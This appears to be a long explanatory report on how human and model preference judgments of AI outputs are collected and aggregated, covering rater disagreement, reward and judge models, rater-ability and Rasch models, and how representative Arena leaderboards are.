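Collecting two comparisons per rater needn't require extra votes if raters already judge many pairs. A developer only has to record which votes came from the same person, for example by giving each rater a random code. According to Ge and colleagues, preference datasets typically leave this information out.

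### Choosing the best of three

Evaluators can also learn more from each rater by asking for the best of three outputs. In the example with three answers to the biology question, this would separate the two populations even if each rater answered only once.

| Answer chosen as best | Population 1 | Population 2 | Raters choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare option | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| One-line reason | 0% | 50% | 33% |
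| Full explanation | 50% | 50% | 33% |

Halpern and colleagues report a general result by Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, who assume that each rater's choices reflect hidden values for the outputs. Under certain conditions on how those values vary, having raters pick the best of three outputs is enough to identify the distribution of values almost completely, while pairwise choices are not enough.

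This method doesn't require a record of who cast each vote, but raters have to read a third output. An evaluator who wanted to cover every group of three would also have far fewer votes for each, because twenty outputs form 1,140 such groups but only 190 pairs.

### Labels, ratings and response times

None of these methods involves asking raters directly how much they care. Evaluators can ask whether an output is "slightly" or "significantly" better, or have raters grade each output separately. They can also time each choice, because people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. After a 50–50 vote, each of these signals could help evaluators tell mild preferences from strong ones.

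| Signal | Raters who barely care | Two passionate camps |
|---|---|---|
| Strength label | Mostly "slightly better" | Mostly "significantly better" |
| Separate grades | Close together | Far apart |
| Response time | Slower | Faster |

Strength labels add little work, since raters have already compared the outputs. Ge and colleagues argue that these labels are often easier to give than numerical values, and note that many preference datasets already include them. They also prove that asking each rater just once whether one output is much better than another can reveal the full distribution of weights. Their proof assumes that every rater has the same threshold for "much better". If one rater uses the label for any clear preference and another saves it for cases where the other output is terrible, they will appear to differ in how strongly they feel even when they only use the label differently.

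Developers also have to decide how much a strong preference should count, for example when 40 raters find an output significantly better than its rival and 60 find it slightly worse. According to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the HelpSteer2-Preference project studied two ways of using strength labels in a Bradley–Terry model. One gives strong preferences more weight, and the other sets a wider target gap between the fitted scores.

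| Weight of a "significantly better" vote | Output's share of the weighted votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |

The output loses with a weight of 1 and wins with a weight of 3, but the labels don't determine which weight is right. Weighting the labels also gives raters a reason to exaggerate.

Grading each output separately requires two judgments instead of one, but no extra reading. Separate grades show how far apart two outputs are and whether both are poor, but they bring back the differences in how raters use a scale. Suppose one rater gives two outputs 5 and 1, while three others give them 3 and 4. The first output has the higher mean, 3.5 to 3.25, even though three of the four raters prefer the second. That may be the right result if the first rater cares four times as much as each of the others, but not if they simply like using the ends of the scale. Grades can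 also hide small preferences, because a rater may give both outputs a 4 while liking one slightly more.

Response times are the easiest signal to collect, since software can record them without asking raters anything. Halpern and colleagues cite recent work showing that they can contain information about the strength of preferences that votes don't capture. But reading can take much longer than deciding. At 240 words a minute, a 600-word reply takes two and a half minutes to read, so a few seconds of hesitation could easily go unnoticed. A quick click may also reflect carelessness rather than a strong preference, and a rater who stops to answer the phone may look undecided.

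Evaluators could reduce these problems by comparing each rater's times with their usual speed on replies of similar length. They could also check any of the three signals by repeating some questions. If a rater calls one reply significantly better and then chooses the other a week later, the first answer probably didn't reflect a strong preference.

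## Is disagreement among raters error or difference of opinion?

Taste and ambiguous prompts seem to explain more of the disagreement over AI outputs than mistakes do, but the evidence is indirect. An evaluator can improve a ranking by filtering out dissenting votes or giving them less weight if they are mistakes, but if they are opinions, this removes some people's preferences from the result.

### How often raters disagree

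In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several people judged the same pair of replies. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs, choosing the better reply or a tie and marking each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored the helpfulness of both replies in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as significant.

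They called a pair "diverging" if raters disagreed about which reply was better and at least one of them had a significant preference.

| Votes from four raters | Diverging pair? |
|---|---|
| Three say A is slightly better, one says B is slightly better | No, because every preference is slight |
| Three say A is significantly better, one says tie | No, because nobody prefers B |
| Three say A is significantly better, one says B is slightly better | Yes |
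| Two say A is significantly better, two say B is significantly better | Yes |

By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each reply had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. Zhang and colleagues also measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

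These figures are compatible with either explanation. Suppose every pair had a correct answer and each rater independently found it 88% of the time. Ignoring ties, four raters would still disagree on 40% of pairs. This share would rise with the number of raters, from 32% in groups of three to 47% in groups of five.

### Why they disagree

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed ten categories of causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they agreed about the causes.

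| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 53 or 356 words on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two levels of detail on Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear task | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
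| Safety | Whether to suggest ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| The system's abilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways to reject a prejudiced premise | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | A false claim about a mathematical algorithm | 14% | 24% |

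The columns add up to more than 100% because raters can disagree about a pair for several reasons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of them.

The table shows that there was usually a sensible reason to disagree, but not that raters disagreed for that reason. Raters could disagree about two replies of different lengths because one rater was careless. Pairs on which everyone agrees may also differ in length, so we would need to know how common each feature is among those pairs too. The category for errors covers mistakes in the replies, which raters may miss or judge more or less harshly. No category covers a rater pressing the wrong button, which would leave no trace in the text.

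The percentages are also imprecise. In a sample of 100 pairs, a category that accounts for 40% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The three researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6 for each dataset. The percentages depend on the mix of prompts too, since disagreements over safety and kinds of refusal were common in MultiPref but absent from the HelpSteer2 sample.

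Asking each rater about the same pair twice, as in the previous section, would provide more direct evidence. If taste explains most of the disagreement, raters should usually vote the same way both times.

### What reward models learn from divided votes

A reward model could respond to a diverging pair by giving both replies similar scores. To see whether this happens, Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

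One model predicted HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness scores after training on a single combined score for each reply.

| Raters' votes on the pair | Average gap between predicted scores |
|---|---|
| Nobody opposes the majority's choice | 1.57 |
| Most raters call it a tie | 0.86 |
| Diverging | 1.22 |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

The gap for pairs with significant preferences on both sides was 85% as large as the gap for pairs where nobody opposed the majority. It was also larger than the gap for diverging pairs in general, so the model was more decisive where raters disagreed more sharply.

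Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a small gap could identify the sharply divided pairs, using six versions of the reward models, which used either Bradley–Terry or predicted grades. In a random draw of one sharply divided pair and one high-agreement pair, the divided pair would have the smaller gap 44–49% of the time, depending on the version, which is about what chance would give.

Training on every vote instead of the majority's choice made the Bradley–Terry model for MultiPref less confident overall, but the gaps between its scores still didn't separate divided pairs from the rest. The model's average probability for the reply it scored higher fell from 79% to 67% when raters agreed, and from 66% to 58% when most raters called a tie.

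Mathematically, Bradley–Terry can predict a 50% win rate by giving two replies the same score. But a reward model has to predict the split from the text of a new pair, and the Bradley–Terry reward models hadn't learned to recognise which pairs would divide people. Models that predict a range of scores for each reply did somewhat better.

### Judge models, refusals and clarifying questions

Many benchmarks replace human raters with a judge model, an AI system that picks the better of two replies. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge with the instructions from Arena-Hard, an automated benchmark, and counted how often the judge picked a winner rather than declaring a tie.

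| Human votes on the pair | Judge names a winner, MultiPref | Judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposes the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most raters call it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge was at least as decisive when people disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, this was true only for the sharpest disagreements.

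Even a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would distort the scores, because it would turn a 55% win rate into 100%. Developers cause the same distortion when they keep only the majority's answer.

The judge also had consistent preferences on questions that divided people. When one reply complied with a request and the other refused, the complying reply won 68% of the time and lost 18%. When both replies refused, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, while those that plainly stated they couldn't comply won 22%.

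Unclear prompts produced a similar bias. A judge model gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that answered several possible meanings of the prompt, and 6.94 to responses that asked the user which one they meant. A developer whose system asks for clarification would therefore lose points for a policy that many users might prefer.

### Filtering out the pairs that divide people

Developers sometimes avoid the problem by removing pairs with high disagreement. According to Zhang and colleagues, the original release of HelpSteer2 had about 10,000 pairs and left out such pairs. They put them back for their study.

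Filtering out pairs that divide raters makes sense if the votes on a pair are mostly mistakes, but otherwise it can make preferences look more uniform than they are. Suppose raters compare long and short replies to 100 prompts. On 70 prompts, everyone prefers the long reply, and on the other 30, they split evenly. Long replies then win 85% of the votes, a lead of 301 Elo points. Without the 30 divided pairs, they win 100%. The filtered votes contain no evidence that anyone likes short replies, but a reward model trained on them will still have to score replies to prompts like the missing 30.

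Zhang and colleagues recommend filtering for a different purpose. They want benchmarks of general ability to include only examples on which people agree, so that judge models don't penalise reasonable policies. They used one of their reward models to find the most divisive 5% of prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations, and read all 50. In 21 of them, some systems complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying reply every time. In eight others, the task was unclear. A system asked for clarification in six of these, and the judge preferred another reply in five of the six.

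When a prompt divides people, removing it from a benchmark is easier to defend than removing it from training data, because the system still has to learn how to answer it. But the benchmark then doesn't measure how systems handle such prompts, so developers would need a separate test for that.

### Twenty-five raters per item

A small group of raters can't measure very precisely how divided a population is. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) treats p, the share of people who prefer a reply, as the quantity to estimate, and gives the variance of an estimate from m randomly chosen raters as p(1 − p)/m. If the population is evenly split, the standard error is 25 percentage points with 4 raters and 10 percentage points with 25 raters.

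*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used 50 open-ended prompts with no single correct answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time. For each prompt, raters graded 15 replies from 1 to 5 and compared ten pairs of replies. Each reply and each pair received 25 judgments, for a total of 31,250. Raters often disagreed, which is hard to attribute to factual errors on prompts like these, though some raters may have been careless.

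Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human judgments with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four judge models. They report that the correlations dropped substantially on the items where raters disagreed most. Like Zhang and colleagues' result, this suggests that automated scores are least reliable when people are divided, but the result depends on how Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement.

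For grades, they used Shannon entropy, which is highest when raters spread their votes evenly over all five grades. Entropy does not depend on how far apart the grades are.

| Grades from the raters | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| Half give 3, half give 4 | 1.00 |
| Half give 1, half give 5 | 1.00 |
| A fifth give each grade | 2.32 |

The first reply mildly appeals to everyone and the second is as contested as possible, but they have the same entropy. Entropy is therefore highest for the items with the most scattered grades, which may not be the items that divide raters into two opposed camps.

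For pairs, the measure was

1 − [max(C₁, C₂) + ½ · C_tie] / C_total,

where C₁ and C₂ count the raters who prefer each reply and C_tie counts those who call a tie. If 13 raters prefer one reply and 12 the other, the result is 0.48. If all 25 call a tie, the result is 0.50, so this measure treats unanimous indifference as slightly more disagreement than a near-even split.

Correlations also tend to fall when the human averages lie close together, as they do when raters spread their grades widely and most averages end up near 3. Suppose an automated score equals the human average plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the human averages have a standard deviation of 0.8, the correlation is 0.85. If their standard deviation is 0.3, the correlation is only 0.51, even though the errors are no larger. Jiang and colleagues also found weaker correlations among replies of similar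 quality, which fits this explanation. So the drop may partly reflect how close the averages are, not just trouble scoring outputs that raters disagree about.

### Giving each rater an ability score

If some raters are more accurate than others, an evaluator can estimate each rater's reliability together with the scores of the outputs. One method is CrowdBT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013. As *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) explains, it gives rater k a reliability η_k between 0 and 1 and sets

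P_k(i ≻ j) = η_k · p_ij + (1 − η_k) · (1 − p_ij),

where p_ij is the usual Bradley–Terry probability. A rater with η_k = 1 follows the shared scores, one with η_k = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with η_k = 0 votes as if the scores were reversed.

Other methods multiply the difference between two scores by the rater's ability a_k:

P_k(i ≻ j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_k · (θ_i − θ_j))).

If every rater has an ability of 1, this is ordinary Bradley–Terry. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, use a version in which ability must be positive. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, also allow negative values. For two outputs that are 174 Elo points apart, or one unit of log-odds, the formula gives these probabilities:

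| Rater's ability | Chance of choosing the higher-scored output |
|---|---|
| 2 | 88% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 27% |

Ability also determines how much a vote affects the scores. In am-ELO, each vote pushes output i's score by an amount proportional to

a_k · (S − P_k(i ≻ j)),

where S is 1 if the rater preferred i, 0 if they preferred j, and ½ if they called a tie. Votes from a rater with an ability of 0 have no effect, and votes from a rater with negative ability count in reverse.

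The algorithm estimates each rater's ability from the votes alone. It gives high ability to raters who agree with the fitted ranking, which itself depends mostly on the votes of high-ability raters. Reversing the signs of all the scores and abilities would fit the votes equally well, so Liu and colleagues assume that most raters vote responsibly and require the abilities to add up to 1.

Liu and colleagues tested am-ELO on early Chatbot Arena votes. The data had 33,000 conversations from about 13,000 internet addresses, but they kept only raters with at least 50 votes, which left 42 people and 4,321 votes. They measured predictions on held-out votes with AUC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen winner a higher predicted probability of winning than a randomly chosen loser. Am-ELO scored 0.758 and Elo scored 0.749, while guessing would score 0.5. The gain is small, and the method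 needs far more votes per person than most visitors to a public leaderboard cast.

### What happens to a coherent minority

Problems arise when raters disagree because they want different things. Suppose 100 raters compare a long, a medium and a short reply. Sixty prefer longer replies. They choose the longer reply 73% of the time when comparing long with medium or medium with short, and 88% of the time when comparing long with short. The other 40 prefer shorter replies just as strongly. We can set the majority's ability to 1 and assume that each rater has cast enough votes for us to estimate their ability well.

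| Method | Ability of the 40 raters | Lead of the long reply over the medium one |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Same as everyone else's | 29 Elo points |
| Positive abilities only | 0 | 174 Elo points |
| Negative abilities allowed | −1 | 174 Elo points |

Bradley–Terry gives the long reply a small lead because the two groups' votes mostly cancel out. If rater abilities can't be negative, the best fit gives no weight to the 40 raters who prefer the short reply, so the scores describe only the majority. CrowdBT and am-ELO instead reverse the minority's votes, counting a vote for the short reply as evidence for the long one. The long reply's lead is then the same as if the 40 raters had never voted, but its margin of error is over a fifth narrower because the reversed votes count as further support.

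The four-output example has the same problem. With a small penalty to keep the scores finite, both kinds of ability model rank the outputs as Copeland's rule does, in the 55 raters' order, with L first and R last. Ability weights can therefore help or hurt a contested output, depending on whether its supporters are in the majority.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their ability score mainly measures how well a rater distinguishes systems and how consistent they are with other raters, but they suggest platforms could exclude or warn raters with low scores and reward those with high ones. This would give people a reason to vote for what they expect others to prefer. On a leaderboard where people write their own prompts, a low score could also mean that someone asks unusual questions.

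A more flexible model of raters doesn't necessarily solve this. *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) drops the Bradley–Terry curve and lets the probability of each choice vary freely between raters. But its guarantee assumes there is a single ranking that every rater leans toward on every pair. The 45 raters in the example violate this assumption on five of the six pairs.

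### When raters are careless or malicious

Ability weights are useful when raters are trying to measure the same thing. Suppose a fifth of the votes in a close contest come from people clicking at random. Bradley–Terry would need about 1,560 votes to be as reliable as it would be with 1,000 careful ones. An evaluator who could identify and ignore the random votes would need only 1,250. Xie and colleagues prove more generally that when abilities differ, a model with a separate ability for each rater uses the votes more efficiently, provided that the model is correct and there are many votes.

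Their proof assumes that raters differ in expertise but not in their underlying preferences. This is reasonable for one of their examples, in which couriers judge how demanding delivery routes are. Researchers could in principle measure a courier's energy use with a wearable device, so some answers are better than others. The assumption is also reasonable when raters compare two solutions to a maths problem, but not when they compare two jokes.

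Malicious votes can do more damage than random errors because they don't average out. If 900 honest votes split 52–48 in favour of system A and a rival's supporters add 100 votes for system B, A's share drops to 46.8% and it loses.

In simulations, Liu and colleagues altered the votes of up to about half of the raters, for example by replacing them with random votes or ties, or by reversing every choice. Weighting raters by ability cut the resulting inconsistency in the rankings to 30% of its level under ordinary Elo. The method also detected the altered raters with an F1 score of 0.90, or up to 0.95 with a stricter threshold.

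The test with reversed votes also shows the method's main weakness. A saboteur who reverses every choice and a sincere rater with the opposite taste can cast the same votes, so a method that detects the saboteur will also flag the sincere rater.

Evaluators can avoid some of the confusion between error and opinion by looking for specific faults instead of disagreement. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) adds a term for each rater's tendency to choose the item on the left or right. If software places the items at random, a careful rater should have no such tendency, whatever their taste. Repeated questions can expose random clicking, and questions with a known answer can show whether a rater is reading the replies. A saboteur could still pass all of these checks by answering the test questions honestly and reversing only the votes that affect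 the result.

### Separating a rater's severity from an output's quality

When raters give grades instead of votes, some differences come from how strict they are. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared ways of collecting expert judgments of aesthetic quality. The raters' average grades ranged from 2.30 for the strictest to 3.65 for the most lenient. An output could therefore get a low average just because strict raters judged it.

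Rasch models, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, can correct for this. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, describe a version for several raters and several questions about each item:

ln(P_g / P_(g−1)) = θ_i − d_q − s_k − t_g.

Here P_g is the probability that a rater gives grade g, and P_(g−1) is the probability of the next grade down. The item's score is θ_i, d_q is the difficulty of getting a high grade on question q, s_k is the rater's severity, and t_g is the threshold for grade g. Suppose a lenient rater choosing between a 3 and a 4 has a 62% chance of giving an output a 4. A rater one unit more severe would have a 38% chance of doing so. If both raters have graded enough of the same outputs, the model can estimate this difference and remove it from the scores.

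Severity has no effect on a pairwise vote in this kind of model, because it lowers both outputs by the same amount:

(θ_i − s_k) − (θ_j − s_k) = θ_i − θ_j.

A Rasch model therefore offers some of the benefit of pairwise comparison while keeping the grades. But the formula above assumes that raters differ only in severity. In the aesthetic study, the share of grades that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81% across raters. Someone who gives many 1s and 5s isn't especially strict or lenient, so a single severity term can't account for the difference.

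A single severity value for each rater also can't represent a rater who likes short replies, since that rater is lenient towards some outputs and severe towards others. Evaluators can add a term that lets severity vary with the kind of item. Sachdeva and Boudol did this for nine AI systems that rated social media comments for hate speech, using a scale based on ratings from 11,143 people. They tested whether each system's severity changed depending on which of 14 groups a comment targeted, and found a statistically significant change in 82 of the 126 pairings of system and group. All nine systems, for example, rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their overall severity would predict.

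The same kind of term could show that some human raters are consistently harder on long replies, but not whether that is a bias to remove or a preference to respect. Sachdeva and Boudol describe a tradition that treats a poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the quality being measured. If a minority of raters disagreed with the rest but agreed with each other, an evaluator in this tradition would ask whether one scale can describe everyone, whereas am-ELO would give those raters a low ability score.

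## How well does one leaderboard represent the people who voted?

A single Bradley–Terry ranking predicts the average vote well, but it fits some groups of voters better than others. Studies published in 2026 found that rankings of AI systems vary with voters' language and age. They also reported very large differences between small groups and between individual users, but these are hard to distinguish from noise when there are few votes.

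### Votes that cancel out

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) argues that Arena's votes are too varied for one ranking to explain. It analyses 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 systems, with prompts in 116 languages.

By their count, 72% of the decisive votes are cancelled by an opposite vote on the same two systems. This is less disagreement than it sounds, because the cancelled votes include those on both sides. If a system wins 60 of 100 votes against a rival, the 40 votes against it cancel 40 of the votes for it, so 80% of the votes cancel. At 72%, the favourite in each pair won about 64% of the time on average. As in the earlier Elo example, that win rate doesn't show whether voters are firmly divided.

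Moondra and colleagues also found that the global ranking gave the winning system at least a 70% chance of winning in only about a tenth of votes. They acknowledge that this is partly because Arena tends to pair systems with similar scores. If a system wins 60% of its votes against a rival, a prediction of 60% is accurate, even though it doesn't help much in guessing the next vote.

The paper reports that only 50 points separated the top 50 systems on Arena's website in May 2026, and it converts that gap to a 53% chance that the top system beats the fiftieth. On the usual Elo scale, a 50-point gap gives a 57% chance.

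Their comparison of languages is better evidence that one ranking fits some voters better than others. They grouped the votes by language, language family, type of task and combinations of these, then fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking to each of the 388 groups with at least 50 votes. In the rankings for single language families, the global top five were on average 5 to 14 places away from their global positions. Grok 4 ranked third globally but last of 52 in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa.

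Some of this movement is noise. A group with 50 votes on 52 systems has about two comparisons per system. In the group for creative writing in Italian, Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 beat an experimental version of Amazon's Nova. Bradley–Terry ranked all four in a single order, even though nobody had compared either of the first two with either of the last two.

Language is a property of the prompt as well as the voter. If Grok 4 wrote poor Arabic, Arabic speakers would rank it low even if they had the same tastes as everyone else. The votes Moondra and colleagues used don't identify the voters, so the researchers couldn't separate differences between people from inconsistency within one person.

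### How many rankings does it take to cover the votes?

Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the global ranking with a small set of rankings, which they call a portfolio. A ranking r covers a vote for system a over system b if

P_r(a ≻ b) ≥ 1 − λ,

where λ is the largest error that the evaluator will accept. With λ at 0.35, a ranking has to give the winner at least a 65% chance. A set of rankings covers a vote if at least one of them does.

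Their simplest algorithm builds a set by picking the ranking that covers the most votes, then the one that covers the most of the remaining votes, and so on. Five rankings covered more than 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. At λ = 0.35, the five came from votes on Thai prompts, creative prompts in Dutch, maths in Japanese, code in Arabic and specialist knowledge in Romanian.

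Moondra and colleagues conclude that nearly all users fall into one of five clusters of preferences. The measure can't support this, because it counts a vote as covered if any of the rankings agrees with it. An English speaker's vote, for example, counts as covered if it agrees with the Thai ranking. Two rankings with widely spaced scores, one the exact reverse of the other, would cover every vote.

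Five random rankings would do about as well as the researchers' five. If their scores were widely spaced, each would have a 50% chance of covering any given vote. The chance that at least one covers it is

1 − (1/2)⁵ = 96.9%.

Small groups of votes tend to produce widely spread scores like these, because a system that wins or loses all of its few contests gets an extreme score. Moondra and colleagues also fit rankings to random groups of votes, and the scores were much closer together than in the language groups. This supports a real effect of language if the random groups were as small as the language groups.

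A fairer test would assign each vote to a ranking based on its language and task, then measure how well that ranking predicted votes it hadn't been fitted to. The prompt-based predictions by Frick and colleagues, described earlier, passed a test of this kind. Their result shows that one ranking loses information about prompts, but it doesn't show that five rankings are enough to represent the voters.

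The researchers also looked for a small set of systems in which each voter would like at least one. For each vote, they estimated the chance that the voter would find a system at least as good as the one the voter had chosen, and counted the vote as covered if that chance was at least 80%.

| Number of systems | Top of the global ranking | Set chosen by the simple algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6% | 29.5% |
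| 3 | 12.1% | 46.8% |
| 6 | 20.9% | 61.1% |
| 10 | 34.5% | 73.5% |

The global list does badly partly because its first two systems are both versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and adding the second raises coverage by less than a percentage point. This is a good reason not to offer people the top few systems on a leaderboard as a varied set of choices. But the percentages depend on guesses about how voters would have judged systems they never saw, and those guesses come from the same 389 rankings, including those with very few votes.

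### One ranking per person

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked systems separately for each user. They used early Chatbot Arena votes on 20 systems and kept the 115 of 13,383 users who had cast at least 25 votes. On average, each of these 115 users had submitted 59 different prompts.

For each user, the researchers ranked the systems the user had judged and compared the result with the global ranking. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other and about 0 when they are unrelated.

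| | Elo | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation with the global ranking | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| 95% interval for the mean | 0.39 to 0.48 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Lowest and highest user | −0.32 and 0.90 | −0.55 and 0.75 |

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the global ranking is misleading for most users. They suggest that Bradley–Terry captures individual preferences that Elo averages out.

Having few votes per user would also lower the correlations. With 59 votes on 20 systems, each system has about six contests, and most of the 190 possible pairs never meet. To get a rough idea of the effect, suppose that a user has exactly the same preferences as everyone else and that the systems' true scores have a standard deviation of 100 Elo points. After n contests, a system's score has a standard error of about 347/√n points, so the expected correlation is roughly

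100 / √(100² + 347²/n).

| Votes from the user | Contests per system | Expected correlation with the global ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 59 | 5.9 | 0.57 |
| 380 | 38 | 0.87 |

The mean correlation under Elo, 0.43, is within the range that this calculation gives for users with 25 to 59 votes and no unusual tastes. If the true scores had a wider spread, with a standard deviation of 150 points, the expected correlation for a user with 59 votes would be 0.72, and real differences in taste could explain more of the gap between 0.43 and 1. The small number of votes per user could therefore explain much of that gap, and possibly nearly all of it.

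The Bradley–Terry figure is harder to explain, because it comes from the same votes. A system with three contests and an even chance in each will win all three or lose all three a quarter of the time. Bradley–Terry then has no finite best-fitting score for it, so its rank may depend on the settings of the fitting software. Elo's small updates keep systems with few contests near their starting rating, so Bradley–Terry could be much noisier than Elo. But systems that win all their contests should still tend to be good, so noise doesn't easily explain a drop to almost zero, and the calculation may be worth checking.

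Gârbacea and colleagues don't test the explanation directly. Their intervals measure the uncertainty in the mean across 115 users, not the reliability of any one user's ranking. They could have split each user's votes into two random halves and compared the resulting rankings. If a user's halves disagreed with each other as much as with the global ranking, the low correlation would not be evidence of unusual taste. They could also have drawn 59 votes at random from all users and treated them as one person's. Neither check appears in their main results.

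They do offer some indirect evidence of real differences. They trained a neural network to predict each user's scores from the topics and writing style of the user's prompts. Its error was lower than that of a simple average, by 35% for Elo scores and 12% for Bradley–Terry scores. If the differences were pure noise, the network could not have predicted them. However, they tested the network on only 18 users and chose its settings by how well it predicted those same 18, which makes the results look better than they would on new users.

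### Where one score per system mispredicts votes

A single ranking can also fail for reasons other than small samples. As described earlier, Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between related systems on Arena are more one-sided than Bradley–Terry predicts. For example, the model predicted that Yi-Large-Preview would win 55% of its votes against Yi-Large, but it won 65% of the 229 votes.

One test of the Bradley–Terry model did not rely on fitted scores. For each pair of systems, it compared the log-odds from their direct contests with the log-odds implied by their results against shared opponents. If the model holds, the first should rise one for one with the second. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated systems, but 1.10 for systems from the same company, 1.23 for different sizes of one generation and 1.28 for versions of one model.

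Bakshi and colleagues can't determine the cause from Arena's votes. Similar replies may be easier to compare, or voters may have different tastes. Suppose a company releases an old and a new version of a model with the same chatty tone. Half of the voters like the tone and half dislike it, each by one unit of log-odds, and everyone thinks the new version is better by 0.4 units. An unrelated system lacks the tone but is otherwise as good as the old version.

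| Contest | Voters who like the tone | Voters who dislike it | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version over unrelated system | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| New version over unrelated system | 80% | 35% | 58% |
| New version over old version | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The results against the unrelated system imply that the new version should win 58% of votes against the old one. It wins 60%, because both versions have the tone, so the tone doesn't divide voters in this comparison. In log-odds, the direct result is 1.27 times as large as the implied one, close to the ratio Bakshi and colleagues found for different sizes of a model.

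Voters with identical tastes could produce the same three win rates if they found the two versions easier to tell apart. To test whether tastes differ, an evaluator could ask each voter to compare each version with the unrelated system, on different prompts. About 60% of voters will give the same verdict both times if tastes differ as in the table, compared with 50% if voters have identical tastes.

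A company's most practical way to find out whether its new version is better than the old one is to compare them directly. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate to within three percentage points. Estimates from contests against other systems stayed 2.5 points off, even with more votes.

### Voters who become harder to please

Voters also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 comparing systems whose versions were fixed. If the same two systems received harsher votes later, the systems were probably not the reason.

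"Both are bad" made up 17.1% of these votes, and its share rose steadily in several comparisons.

| What the comparison holds fixed | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| The pair of systems | 1.71 points |
| The pair of systems, using only each voter's first recorded vote | 1.25 points |
| The pair of systems and the voter, separately | 1.90 points |
| The same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 points |

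The rise also appears within the same voter, so changes in who votes can't fully explain it. However, each "voter" is a network address, so a few may be several people. Harder prompts don't seem to be the main cause, since adjusting for the prompts' content, length and number of turns only reduced the monthly rise from 1.71 to 1.57 points. Voters may have started to expect more or become better at spotting flaws, but the votes don't show which.

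Over the same period, the systems on Arena improved enough that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes on the whole site barely changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%, so voters' standards seem to have risen about as fast as the systems improved.

The relative preferences were much steadier. The stronger system in each pair won about two-thirds of the decisive votes, and this share showed no trend in 2024, when people cast 92% of the votes. It fell in 2023, but the data for those months are sparse.

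Rising standards can still affect the scores, depending on how an evaluator counts "both are bad" votes. Suppose 100 votes include 42 for one system, 21 for the other, 20 ties and 17 for "both are bad". About eight months later, "both are bad" has risen to 30 and the decisive votes have fallen to 50, still split two to one. If the evaluator leaves out ties and "both are bad" votes, the gap between the systems stays at 120 Elo points. If the evaluator counts each of these votes as half a win for each system, the gap shrinks from 74 points to 58, although nobody has changed their mind about which system is better.

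Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged systems on a leaderboard as a reference. They estimated the change in standards from the other systems' contests and subtracted it, which reduced the average monthly rise for a system from 1.40 points to 0.19.

### Leaderboards that report results by group

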